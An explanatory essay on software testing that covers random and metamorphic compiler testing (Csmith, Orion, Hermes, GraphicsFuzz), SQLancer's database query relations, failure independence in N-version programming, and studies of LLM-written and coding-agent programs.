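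Csmith treats all compilers as equally suspect, but this test assumed GCC was correct. That is reasonable when one compiler has had decades of testing and the other is a few days old, since almost any disagreement will come from a bug in the new compiler. But the test only checked whether the kernel worked, so it would miss any miscompilation that didn't stop the kernel from working.

Random testing soon exposed many such faults. Regehr (2026) cites results from the project's GitHub page showing that Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. He then ran YARPGen himself, shrank each failing program, and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GCC and LLVM as references. Codex fixed 11 bugs. Most were basic errors in implementing C. For example, converting −8 to an unsigned 32-bit number should give 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat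 the result as −8. Codex made one serious mistake, when Regehr gave it a poorly reduced program that contained undefined behaviour.

After the 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from YARPGen and another 200,000 from Csmith revealed no further miscompilations. If the compiler still failed on one in 43,000 Csmith programs, it would have had less than a 1% chance of passing all 200,000. That is a strong result for the part of C that Csmith uses, but Regehr has no doubt that more bugs remain outside it. He adds that Claude's compiler doesn't really optimise, and most of the bugs that random testers find in mature compilers are in the optimiser.

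The tests also covered only valid programs. A compiler should reject many invalid ones with an error message, and Jones found in *An LLM generated C compiler* that Claude's compiler did this very poorly. Csmith could not have revealed this because it is designed to generate only valid code. McKeeman's lower levels, which use random characters and misused words, would have been a better test.

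## How can a single compiler be checked against itself?

A tester can check a single compiler by compiling two programs that should behave identically, running both, and comparing their outputs. This is a metamorphic test in which the source input is a program, the follow-up input is a rewritten version of it, and the relation is that both must produce the same output. It is useful because some languages have only one widely used compiler, and because comparing several compilers misses any bug they all share.

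The difficulty is knowing whether the two programs should behave identically, which no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs. *EMI Testing*, Su's slides on the method described below, names two long-standing problems: how to produce programs that differ but are equivalent, and how to check that they are. Testers avoid both by changing a program only in ways that cannot affect its behaviour, so the new version is equivalent *by construction*. Adding 0 to a number is one such change, but an optimising compiler would remove the 0, so testers need changes that the compiler can't recognise as harmless.

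### Equivalence on a few inputs

Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, made the problem easier by requiring less. They call two programs P and Q *equivalent modulo inputs* (EMI) for a set of inputs I if

P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I.

The programs may behave differently on any other input. The definition assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose P reads a number x, prints "negative" if x is below 0, and then prints x². Q just prints x². Their outputs differ for x = −3, but the two programs are equivalent modulo the inputs 3 and 5.

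Write C(P) for the code that the compiler C produces from P. If P and Q are equivalent modulo I, a correct compiler must satisfy

C(P)(i) = C(Q)(i) for every i in I.

If the outputs differ for any of these inputs, C has miscompiled at least one of the programs.

This limited equivalence is enough because the tester runs the compiled programs only on inputs in I. The compiler, however, must produce code that works for every input. It has to allow for negative numbers when compiling P but not Q, so it may optimise the two programs quite differently. If one of those optimisations is faulty, the mistake can affect code that runs when x is 3, and the tester will see it.

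For a program that takes no input, EMI is the same as ordinary equivalence. The method still works because a compiler generally cannot determine, without running the program, which statements will execute.

### How Orion works

Le and colleagues built a tool for C compilers called Orion, which tests a program as follows:

1. It compiles the program without optimisation, runs it on the chosen inputs, and records the output and which lines ran.
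2. It goes through the statements that did not run and randomly deletes some of them.
3. It compiles this variant at five optimisation settings, for both 32-bit and 64-bit processors, and runs each result on the same inputs.
4. It reports a bug if the compiler crashes or hangs, or if any output differs from the recorded one.

Le and colleagues usually made about eight variants of each program. They took most of their programs from Csmith, the random generator described earlier. These averaged 4,590 lines, of which 1,327 did not run and so could be deleted.

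Deleting code that doesn't run cannot introduce undefined behaviour into a run that had none. Orion therefore needed only about 1,500 lines of code, compared with 30,000 to 40,000 for Csmith. But it depends on an accurate record of what ran. The recording tool sometimes marked a loop as unexecuted when the program had entered it and left during the first iteration. Deleting such a loop could have caused a false alarm, so Orion deletes a statement only if nothing inside it ran either.

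### Two bugs that deletion exposed

One program in GCC's test suite stores known values in three small structures and passes them to a function, along with two other numbers. The function checks ten of these values and, if any is wrong, calls abort, which stops the program with an error. All ten are right, so none of the abort calls runs. Every compiler Le and colleagues tried compiled this program correctly.

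Orion deleted five of the abort calls. The variant should still have finished normally, but when Clang compiled it for a 32-bit processor with optimisation on, the resulting program aborted. Clang sometimes *inlines* a function, copying its body to the place where the program calls it, but only if the function is small enough. The original function was too big, but the deletions brought it under the limit.

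Inlining exposed a conflict between two optimisations. Each structure held three bytes. According to LLVM's developers, the first optimisation combined the work on them into a single four-byte read. The second detected that this read went past the end of the structure, treated it as undefined behaviour, and left out the instructions that set the structure's values. The remaining checks then found wrong values. The developer who fixed the bug called it "very, very concerning". Telling Clang to inline the function in the original program triggers the same bug, so the deletions mattered only because they made the function smaller.

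The second bug made GCC turn a program that should stop immediately into one that runs forever. In a shortened version of the program, an outer loop counts b down from 4 to −29. It contains an inner loop that never runs, which includes the expression 2147483647 − b. In the original program, the inner loop also contained statements that changed b, so GCC had to leave the expression where it was, but Orion deleted those statements.

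Because b no longer changed inside the inner loop, GCC moved the expression to the outer loop, which does run, to avoid recalculating it. When b reached −1, the result was 2147483648, one more than the largest 32-bit signed integer. GCC's own optimisation had introduced this overflow, but GCC treated it as undefined behaviour in the program and produced an endless loop.

### What Orion found, and why

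In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 reports on GCC and LLVM. The developers confirmed 147 distinct bugs and had fixed 110 of them by March 2014. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 were miscompilations, 33 were crashes, and 19 made the compiler hang or run extremely slowly. None of the original programs had triggered a bug before Orion changed it. Orion found 46 miscompilations in GCC, slightly more than Csmith had found in GCC over several years. Other people later ran into one of these bugs when GCC miscompiled the video player MPlayer.

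Le and colleagues also promoted EMI as a way to test compilers on real-world code, but 191 of their 195 bug reports came from Csmith's random programs, three from compiler test suites and one from an open-source project. Variants of real software revealed many inconsistencies, but apart from one crash, the researchers could not report them because they could not shrink the failing programs enough.

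It is also unclear how much of Orion's success came from comparing equivalent programs. Orion compares an optimised variant with the unoptimised original, so it changes both the program and the optimisation level. Su's slides show that a tester could have found both bugs above by compiling only the variant, with and without optimisation.

*RVISmith* (2025), a study of compiler support for RISC-V vector instructions, evaluated these comparisons separately. Comparing different compilers and optimisation levels was enough to detect every new bug. Comparing equivalent programs on one compiler at one setting detected only four, all crashes. That result depends on how the study built its equivalent programs, and better variants might have found more. But the result suggests that Orion's variants were valuable partly because they were new, valid test programs, whatever the tester compared them with.

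### Inserting code and changing code that runs

Orion can make only a limited number of variants because it only deletes code. Its successor, Athena, also inserts code into parts of the program that don't run. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) explains that Athena chooses its deletions and insertions by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search method that builds each candidate by altering the previous one.

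In an example from Su's slides, a loop sets h to 0 if f is 0, and otherwise to the remainder of 1 divided by f. Since f is 0, the program never does the division. Athena replaced an unexecuted assignment elsewhere in the loop with an instruction to leave the loop if h is not 0. GCC then moved the division in front of the loop, just as it had moved a calculation that never ran in the endless loop example. The program now did the division without first checking f, and crashed.

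Sun, Le and Su (2016), in *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*, point out two weaknesses of changing only unexecuted code. The compiler may work out that the code can never run and remove it, which makes the change pointless. And if the compiler miscompiles only that code, the output won't reveal the mistake. Their tool, Hermes, therefore changes code that does run. It records the values that variables take at various points in the program, then makes three kinds of change:

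- It inserts a condition that is false for the recorded values, with random code inside.
- It puts an existing statement inside a condition that is true for those values.
- It inserts a block that changes some variables, uses the new values, and then restores the old ones.

Code in the third kind of block runs, so Hermes has to keep it free of undefined behaviour. It builds each expression one operation at a time and checks every operation against the possible values. For example, if a variable was ever 0 at that point, Hermes doesn't divide by it.

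One such block set a variable to 1 and tested whether 9 was less than the variable. Clang's analysis did not account for the 9 and treated the test as always true, so the compiled program aborted.

Between May 2015 and March 2016, Hermes found 168 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, 76 of them miscompilations. Athena had found 72 bugs in 19 months. When Sun and colleagues gave Athena the original programs behind 28 of Hermes's bugs, it could reproduce only three. That comparison favours Hermes, because it includes only bugs that Hermes had already found. A fault in Hermes also caused one false alarm by introducing undefined behaviour into a variant.

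The project's website at UC Davis gives a total of 1,602 bug reports for GCC and LLVM, with 1,007 bugs fixed. The total is undated, but the newest paper listed beside it is from May 2018. EMI found only some of these bugs, because the group had also developed other methods, including one that tries every pattern of variable use in a program.

*QEMI* (2026) adapts EMI to test software for quantum computers, and *Soliduzz* (2026) applies a version of it to compilers for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

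### Graphics drivers with no single right image

A *shader* is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, typically to work out the colour of each pixel. The graphics driver on the user's device contains a compiler that translates shaders while an app is running. Comparing rival drivers is unreliable because the language standard leaves some details of decimal arithmetic open, so correct drivers can produce slightly different images. In *Automated Testing of Graphics Shader Compilers*, Donaldson, Evrard and colleagues (2017) instead tested each driver against itself. They called their tool GLFuzz and later renamed it GraphicsFuzz.

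Graphics chips usually lack the tools that Orion needs to record which code ran. GraphicsFuzz instead adds its own code that never runs. It gives the shader an extra input of two numbers, which are always 0 and 1 when the shader runs but aren't available during compilation. Code inserted under the condition "the first number is greater than the second" will never run, but the compiler still has to handle it. GraphicsFuzz also uses these numbers in place of literal zeros and ones, so the compiler cannot simply remove an added 0.

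GraphicsFuzz makes six kinds of change:

- inserting code that never runs;
- inserting jumps that never run, such as an early exit from a loop;
- inserting code that runs but uses only its own variables;
- rewriting expressions, for example by multiplying by a disguised 1;
- packing several variables into one vector;
- wrapping code in a condition that is always true or a loop that runs once.

Each of the six was necessary to expose at least one bug.

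A harmless change can lead the compiler to reorder arithmetic and alter the rounding, so the images need not match exactly. GraphicsFuzz compares their histograms, which count the pixels in each range of colour, and reports a difference above a set threshold. It then undoes its changes in random batches as long as the images still differ. The driver's developers receive two shaders that differ by a few harmless edits and two images that should look the same.

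Donaldson and colleagues reported more than 60 bugs across 17 combinations of graphics chip and driver, with at least one bug in each. The combinations covered all seven major designers of graphics chips. The most serious bug allowed a malicious web page on a Samsung Galaxy S6 to capture the contents of other browser tabs. Sometimes the compiler had compiled the original shader incorrectly and the variant correctly, so a tester could not assume that the original image was correct.

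Google acquired the GraphicsFuzz company in 2018. Donaldson, Evrard and Thomson used the company's tool to improve the official tests for Vulkan, a standard interface to graphics chips (*Putting Randomized Compiler Testing into Production*, 2020). A driver must pass these tests before its maker can use the Vulkan name. In 18 months they added 122 tests that had exposed bugs and 113 that ran driver code the existing tests had missed.

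Crashes were easy to turn into tests, but wrong images were harder. A reviewer doubted one of the proposed tests because rounding might explain the difference between its images. Donaldson and colleagues withdrew the other wrong-image tests and simplified each by hand until it needed only one shader, which had to produce a plain red image. Their histogram comparison can also miss faults, such as a driver flipping the picture, because a mirror image has the same colours as the original.

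### Rewriting database queries

Database systems also have optimisers. A user writes a query, in a language such as SQL, to specify which rows of a table to find, and the optimiser decides how to find them. If a bug makes the system leave out a row, the user may never notice. SQLancer, a tool by Rigger and colleagues, looks for these *logic bugs* by checking relations between queries.

One of its methods, *ternary logic partitioning* (TLP), splits a query into three that together must return the same rows. Suppose a table of customers lists Ann, aged 45, Ben, aged 28, and Cem, whose age is missing. The query

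SELECT name FROM customers

should return all three names. The tester adds a condition, such as age > 40. In SQL, this is true for Ann, false for Ben and NULL, meaning unknown, for Cem. The three partial queries ask for the rows where the condition is true, false and unknown, so every customer must appear in exactly one of the results.

The table shows results for a correct system and for two invented faults. The first fault makes NOT turn "unknown" into "true", and the second makes the system confuse "greater than" with "less than".

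| Condition added to the query | Correct system | Faulty NOT | "Less than" for "greater than" |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHERE age > 40 | Ann | Ann | Ben |
| WHERE NOT (age > 40) | Ben | Ben, Cem | Ann |
| WHERE (age > 40) IS NULL | Cem | Cem | Cem |
| Combined result | Ann, Ben, Cem | Ann, Ben, Cem, Cem | Ann, Ben, Cem |
| Matches the original query? | yes | no | yes |

TLP catches the first fault because Cem appears twice. It misses the second because Ann and Ben only swap places.

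A second method, NoREC, rewrites a query so that the system can't optimise it, as *SQLaser* (2024) explains. To find customers over 40, the system might use an index, a sorted list of ages that saves it from reading the whole table. The rewritten query, SELECT age > 40 FROM customers, makes it evaluate the condition for every row. The answers here should be true, false and NULL, so the original query should return one row. A faulty index would probably change the number of rows returned, but if the system confused "greater than" with "less than" in both queries, the counts would still match because each would be 1.

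SQLancer's first method can detect that confusion. *Pivoted query synthesis* picks one row, such as Ann's, and builds a query that must return it. SQLancer itself calculates that 45 is greater than 40, so it reports a bug if Ann's row is missing from the result. The drawback is that somebody has to program SQL's operators a second time inside the testing tool. *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (2020) describes about three months of testing SQLite, MySQL and PostgreSQL with this method.

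*DIRT* (2026), a later paper on database testing, credits pivoted query synthesis with at least 121 bugs, NoREC with 51 bugs in optimisers and TLP with 77 logic bugs. It adds that connecting SQLancer to another database system takes a lot of work. A version called SQLancer++ reduces that work. According to *Scaling Automated Database System Testing* (2025), it found 196 bugs. Of these, 140 were logic bugs, and 138 were in systems that SQLancer did not support.

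### Doing the optimiser's work in advance

Orion's deletions trigger a particular optimisation only by luck. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations*, aim at specific ones by rewriting loops the way an optimiser would. They then compile the program before and after the rewrite and compare the outputs. Their tool makes four kinds of change:

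- **Unrolling** repeats the body of a loop so that the loop needs fewer rounds. A loop that runs six times can become one that runs twice, with three copies of the body. If the number of rounds is prime, such as seven, the tool unrolls the first six and leaves the last as it was.
- **Moving invariant code** takes a calculation that gives the same result in every round and puts it before the loop.
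- **Unswitching** takes a condition out of a loop and writes a separate loop for each outcome.
- **Fusion** merges two loops that run the same number of times.

Random programs often lack suitable loops, so for the last three changes the tool can first add the code it needs. This may alter what the program does, but the comparison is still valid because it starts from the program with that code already added.

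In a preliminary evaluation, Wu and colleagues found five bugs that developers confirmed, three in GCC and two in LLVM. They argue that their method can find bugs that all compilers share, which differential testing would miss. It can do this if the bug affects only one of the two versions of a program, but it will also miss a bug that changes both outputs in the same way.

EMI relies heavily on its changes being correct, and some kinds of change need a precise analysis of the program to avoid false alarms, according to *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026). Loops are easy to rewrite incorrectly. For example, moving a calculation out of a loop that never runs can cause an overflow or a division by zero, as it did in GCC.

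The two examples Wu and colleagues describe in detail are less clear-cut than Orion's. In the GCC example, the program multiplies −66,265,337 by 122, which overflows a 32-bit integer. This is undefined behaviour, so no result would be wrong. GCC's fault was that, after the rewrite, its optimiser removed the multiplication together with a check that should have warned about the overflow. In the LLVM example, a loop that should run forever ended. However, since 2011 the C standard has allowed compilers to assume that certain loops with no visible effects will finish, so it is debatable whether LLVM did anything wrong.

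## Do independent versions fail independently?

Differential testing misses a fault whenever the programs it compares give the same wrong output. This happens more often if separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose two programs are each wrong on 1% of inputs, so they nearly always agree. If their failures are independent, both are wrong on only 0.01% of inputs and a comparison exposes 99% of each program's failures, but it exposes none if they always fail together and in the same way.

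The question first mattered for N-version programming, which relies on a majority vote. If three versions fail independently, each with probability p, at least two fail together with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1/1,000, that is about three in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

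Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), explain that supporters also hoped to save on testing by running two versions on many inputs and accepting the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. Two earlier experiments had judged their programs this way and so could not have detected an error the versions shared.

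### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program separately, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program was part of a simplified anti-missile system. It reads radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false results: the launch decision and 240 intermediate results.

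The students received 15 worked examples, and each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. A common set would have removed the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong.

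To find out what independence would predict, write pᵢ for the failure rate of program i. The probability that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all the programs, and the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁.

Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. If the programs failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson published, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Three or more programs failed on 704 of these inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Eight programs failed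 together on two inputs.

All the common faults that Knight and Leveson identified in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain them. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been about 0.3 inputs.

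Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but all programs had to use a comparison function with limited precision, so borderline cases came out wrong. By contrast, one program failed 1,297 times because of a typing mistake, y[i] instead of y[j].

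About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that compilers and tests catch unique slips more easily than common misconceptions.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis, who co-invented N-version programming, and three of his former students at UCLA disputed the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections.

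One objection was that the students had used a casual classroom process and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. They also knew of no data showing that a particular development method or kind of testing reduced shared failures.

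The critics also pointed to their own experiment with six programming languages, in which identical faults were rare. But that experiment counted faults in the code, not inputs on which several programs failed, so it did not test independence. Their 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, while Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left the choice to the programmer. The strongest reply was a repetition by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

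Joseph, another critic, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed if most of its versions failed, even if their outputs differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no usable output has still failed. That is a good answer for an aircraft, but in testing it matters whether the wrong outputs differ, because the tester can see the disagreement and investigate it. The number of shared failures is therefore only an upper limit on the number that a comparison misses.

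However, each result is either true or false, so two programs that get the same result wrong must give the same wrong value. When Knight and Leveson repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 results, the voting systems failed just as before.

Voting did help, cutting the average failure rate from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a group of three, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

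### Why hard inputs cause shared failures

Two programs can fail together even if their faults look unrelated. Knight and Leveson found coincident failures that came from different parts of the code, which puzzled them at first. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together without a common mistake, just because some inputs are harder than others.

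Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on the input x. Pick two programmers at random, so that neither choice affects the other. Each of their programs fails on x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Now let x vary as it would in real use, and write E for the average over inputs. A single program fails with probability E[θ], and two programs fail together with probability E[θ²]. If the failures were independent, the second probability would be (E[θ])². The difference is

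E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ),

the variance of θ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur in use. Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.5, and nobody's program fails on the rest.

- One program fails with probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%.
- Two programs fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5%.
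- Under independence, two programs would fail together with probability 0.01² = 0.01%.

Shared failures are therefore 50 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, even though the programmers never communicated. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

Voting doesn't help in this example. At least two of three programs fail with probability E[3θ² − 2θ³] = 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, the same as for one program. If θ were 0.6 on the hard inputs, voting would raise the failure rate from 1.2% to 1.3%.

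Differential testing does better, because it needs only a disagreement. If θ is again 0.5 and all wrong programs give the same output, three programs disagree on a hard input three-quarters of the time, so the tester usually learns that something is wrong. But in half of these disagreements two programs are wrong and one is right, so a majority vote correctly identifies which programs are wrong only half the time.

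Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all the programs that people might write, so a particular pair may do better or worse. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the quantities in their model are so hard to estimate for a real project that the model is mainly useful for understanding the problem.

### Choosing versions that differ

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs that people develop by different methods. Suppose method A makes an input x hard to the degree θ_A(x), and method B to the degree θ_B(x). One program from each method then fail together with probability

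E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance makes shared failures rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently.

In the example above, suppose 2% of inputs are hard for each method. If the same inputs are hard for every method, two programs using different methods fail together 0.5% of the time. If the two methods share half of their hard inputs, the figure is 0.25%, and if they share none, the programs never fail together.

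Pairing a program from method A with one from method B cannot be worse than the average of pairing two from A and pairing two from B. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, E[θ_A θ_B] is at most half the sum of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. But mixing methods gains nothing if each input is equally hard for both, and a tester can't tell whether that is true from how different the programs look.

### Why compilers seem to be an exception

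Csmith's tests found no case of unrelated compilers producing the same wrong output, which looks much better than the record of the 27 student programs. Yang and colleagues knew of Knight and Leveson's result and offered a hypothesis to explain the difference. A compiler first translates source code into an internal form, and most compiler bugs are in the steps that rework this form. Unrelated compilers use very different internal forms, so a program that is hard for one need not be hard for another, and the covariance, in Littlewood and Miller's terms, would be small.

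This is plausible, but the two studies measured different things. Knight and Leveson counted inputs on which two programs failed, whether or not their outputs matched, while Yang and colleagues looked for identical wrong outputs. Csmith's test programs print a checksum of many variables, so if two compilers miscompiled the same program, the compiled versions would probably print different checksums.

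Csmith also avoids some areas where shared mistakes seem most likely. It is designed to generate programs that don't depend on behavior that the C standard leaves open, and Yang and colleagues say it is poor at finding departures from the standard. Two compiler teams could misread the same obscure rule and make the same mistake without Csmith testing for it.

Independence is especially hard to confirm when failures are rare. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the example of two programs that each fail with probability 1/100,000 in an hour. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they failed together a thousand times as often, once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no shared failure. Experiments can therefore refute independence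 for fairly unreliable programs but can't establish it for very reliable ones.

The same applies to the best compilers that Yang and colleagues tested. On a million random programs, GCC 4.5 gave about 54 wrong results and LLVM 2.8 about two. If these failures were independent, the expected number of programs that both got wrong would be about 0.0001. Even if shared failures were a thousand times more common, the experiment would probably not have found one. The results from older, less reliable versions are better evidence that compilers do not often fail together.

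### Programs that language models write

A language model can write many versions of a program cheaply, which removes the main practical objection to N-version programming. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 competition problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem.

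If two solutions fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two solutions that each fail three of ten tests should share 0.9 failures. If they fail the same three, that is three standard deviations above the average. Across all pairs, shared failures exceeded the expected number by a mean of 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on extreme ones, such as the largest inputs a problem allows.

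This calculation treats all tests as equally hard, which Nogueira and colleagues list as a limitation. It would be a limitation if the aim were to prove that solutions share a mistake, because Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty are enough to cause shared failures. But shared failures weaken a comparison whatever their cause.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured the gain from majority voting as a fraction of the gain expected if programs failed independently. Suppose single programs solve 80% of problems completely, a vote would solve 90% if failures were independent, and the actual vote solves 84%. Voting has then gained 4 of the expected 10 percentage points, a score of 0.4.

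| Programs in the vote | Score, all combinations | Score, same model only | Score, at least two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Going from three programs to five hardly changed the score. Using different programming languages helped a little, and using different prompts barely helped. The choice of models mattered most. With three programs, the best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.59. These figures support Mughal and Bilal's ranking, which put agreement among programs from the same model last.

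Programs that seem to fail differently may still share a mistake. For one problem, programs had to determine whether values on a grid were connected. Researchers examined 34 partly correct solutions and found 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the failures had the same cause. The programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the positions of the values.

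Most of the models were small or already old, and Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest ones. The stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of problems, counting only solutions that passed the basic tests, and no combination of models did better by voting.

### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

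Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex, running 23 models in total. Each combination of tool and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

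| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 127 | about 115 |

The agents' programs had 3.7 times as many shared failures as would be expected if they failed independently, compared with almost ten times for the students' programs. The agents' ratio is lower because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, which raised the expected number. That program accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected shared failures. Among the other 47 programs, about 30 shared failures would be expected, and there were at least 419.

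Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

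Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits another group of failures, where the specification allows two ways of comparing angles that give different answers at limited precision. The mistake about circles looks more like a common misunderstanding of geometry, like those Knight and Leveson found among their students.

Changing the tool or programming language often did not change which inputs caused failures. Ron and colleagues paired programs written by different tools, leaving out those that never failed. In 87 of the 158 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

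Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But much of the improvement comes from outvoting the one very poor program, without which the average for single programs would be about 173.

A tester who compared two programs with the mistake about circles would probably have seen them agree on every input where the mistake affected the output. Comparing either program with one of the 27 that never failed would have exposed all its failures, but without the reference program the tester could not have known which programs those were.

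## What counts as a fault in a trained neural network?

The students' and coding agents' programs went wrong because of mistakes in their code, such as the wrong formula for a circle. A *neural network* can go wrong even if all the code is right. Programmers write the program that trains the network, but the network's answers depend on thousands or millions of numbers, called *weights*, which the training program adjusts to fit a set of examples. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, notes that a learning algorithm without bugs can still produce a model that misbehaves, and that the examples don't always represent the problem correctly.

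A violated relation can therefore have three explanations. The training program may contain a coding error, or the network may have learned something false from its examples. The tester may also have changed the input so much that the right answer changed too, in which case the violation is a false alarm.

### Coding errors in the program that learns

To test a learning program, the tester changes the training data in a way that should have a predictable effect, trains again, and compares the predictions. *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications* (Murphy, 2008) lists six such changes: adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, shuffling the data, reversing their order, removing some, and adding more. Murphy and his colleagues had identified these changes in an earlier paper, *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic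 Testing* (2008).

In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) applied more specific relations to Weka, a popular open-source package. One program they tested was its *k-nearest-neighbours* classifier, which gives a new case the most common label among the k most similar training examples. It measures similarity by adding up the squared differences in each attribute. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the attributes in the same way for every example must not change the prediction.

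One mutant replaced the instruction "add this square to the total" with "set the total to this square", so only the last attribute counted. Suppose a new case has the attributes (2, 3), and there are two training examples, a red one at (1, 5) and a blue one at (9, 4). With k = 1, swapping the attributes exposes the mistake:

| Program | Squared distance to red | Squared distance to blue | Prediction |
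|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, either order | 5 | 50 | red |
| Faulty, original order | 4 | 1 | blue |
| Faulty, attributes swapped | 1 | 49 | red |

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, this relation failed for the mutant in about 8% of 300 random tests. The usual check on a classifier, *cross-validation*, would have given little reason to suspect a fault. It trains the classifier on part of the labelled data and counts the errors on the rest. On data with clearly separated classes, the mutant had an error rate of 1.55%, against 0.06% for the original program. A single attribute was presumably almost enough to tell those classes apart.

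Other relations were reasonable expectations rather than requirements. Renaming the labels should not affect which group a case belongs to, but it did in Weka when labels tied for first place, because Weka picks whichever comes first in its list. Xie and colleagues did not count this as a defect, since the program has to break ties somehow. With k = 1 there is only one neighbour, so labels cannot tie, and the researchers treated the relation as a requirement.

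They did report defects in Weka's *naive Bayes* classifier, which estimates how probable each label is, given the attributes. Weka rounded every attribute to a multiple of the average gap between its values, so adding a constant to all the values could change how they were rounded and therefore change the prediction. Weka also added 1 to the count of every label. With eight examples and six possible labels, a label that never occurred got a probability of 1/14, or about 7%, and Weka sometimes predicted such labels. But adding 1 is a standard way to handle small samples, so Weka's developers could call it a design choice. Whether it is a fault depends on what the program is supposed to do, as with BWA's choice between equally good positions for a read.

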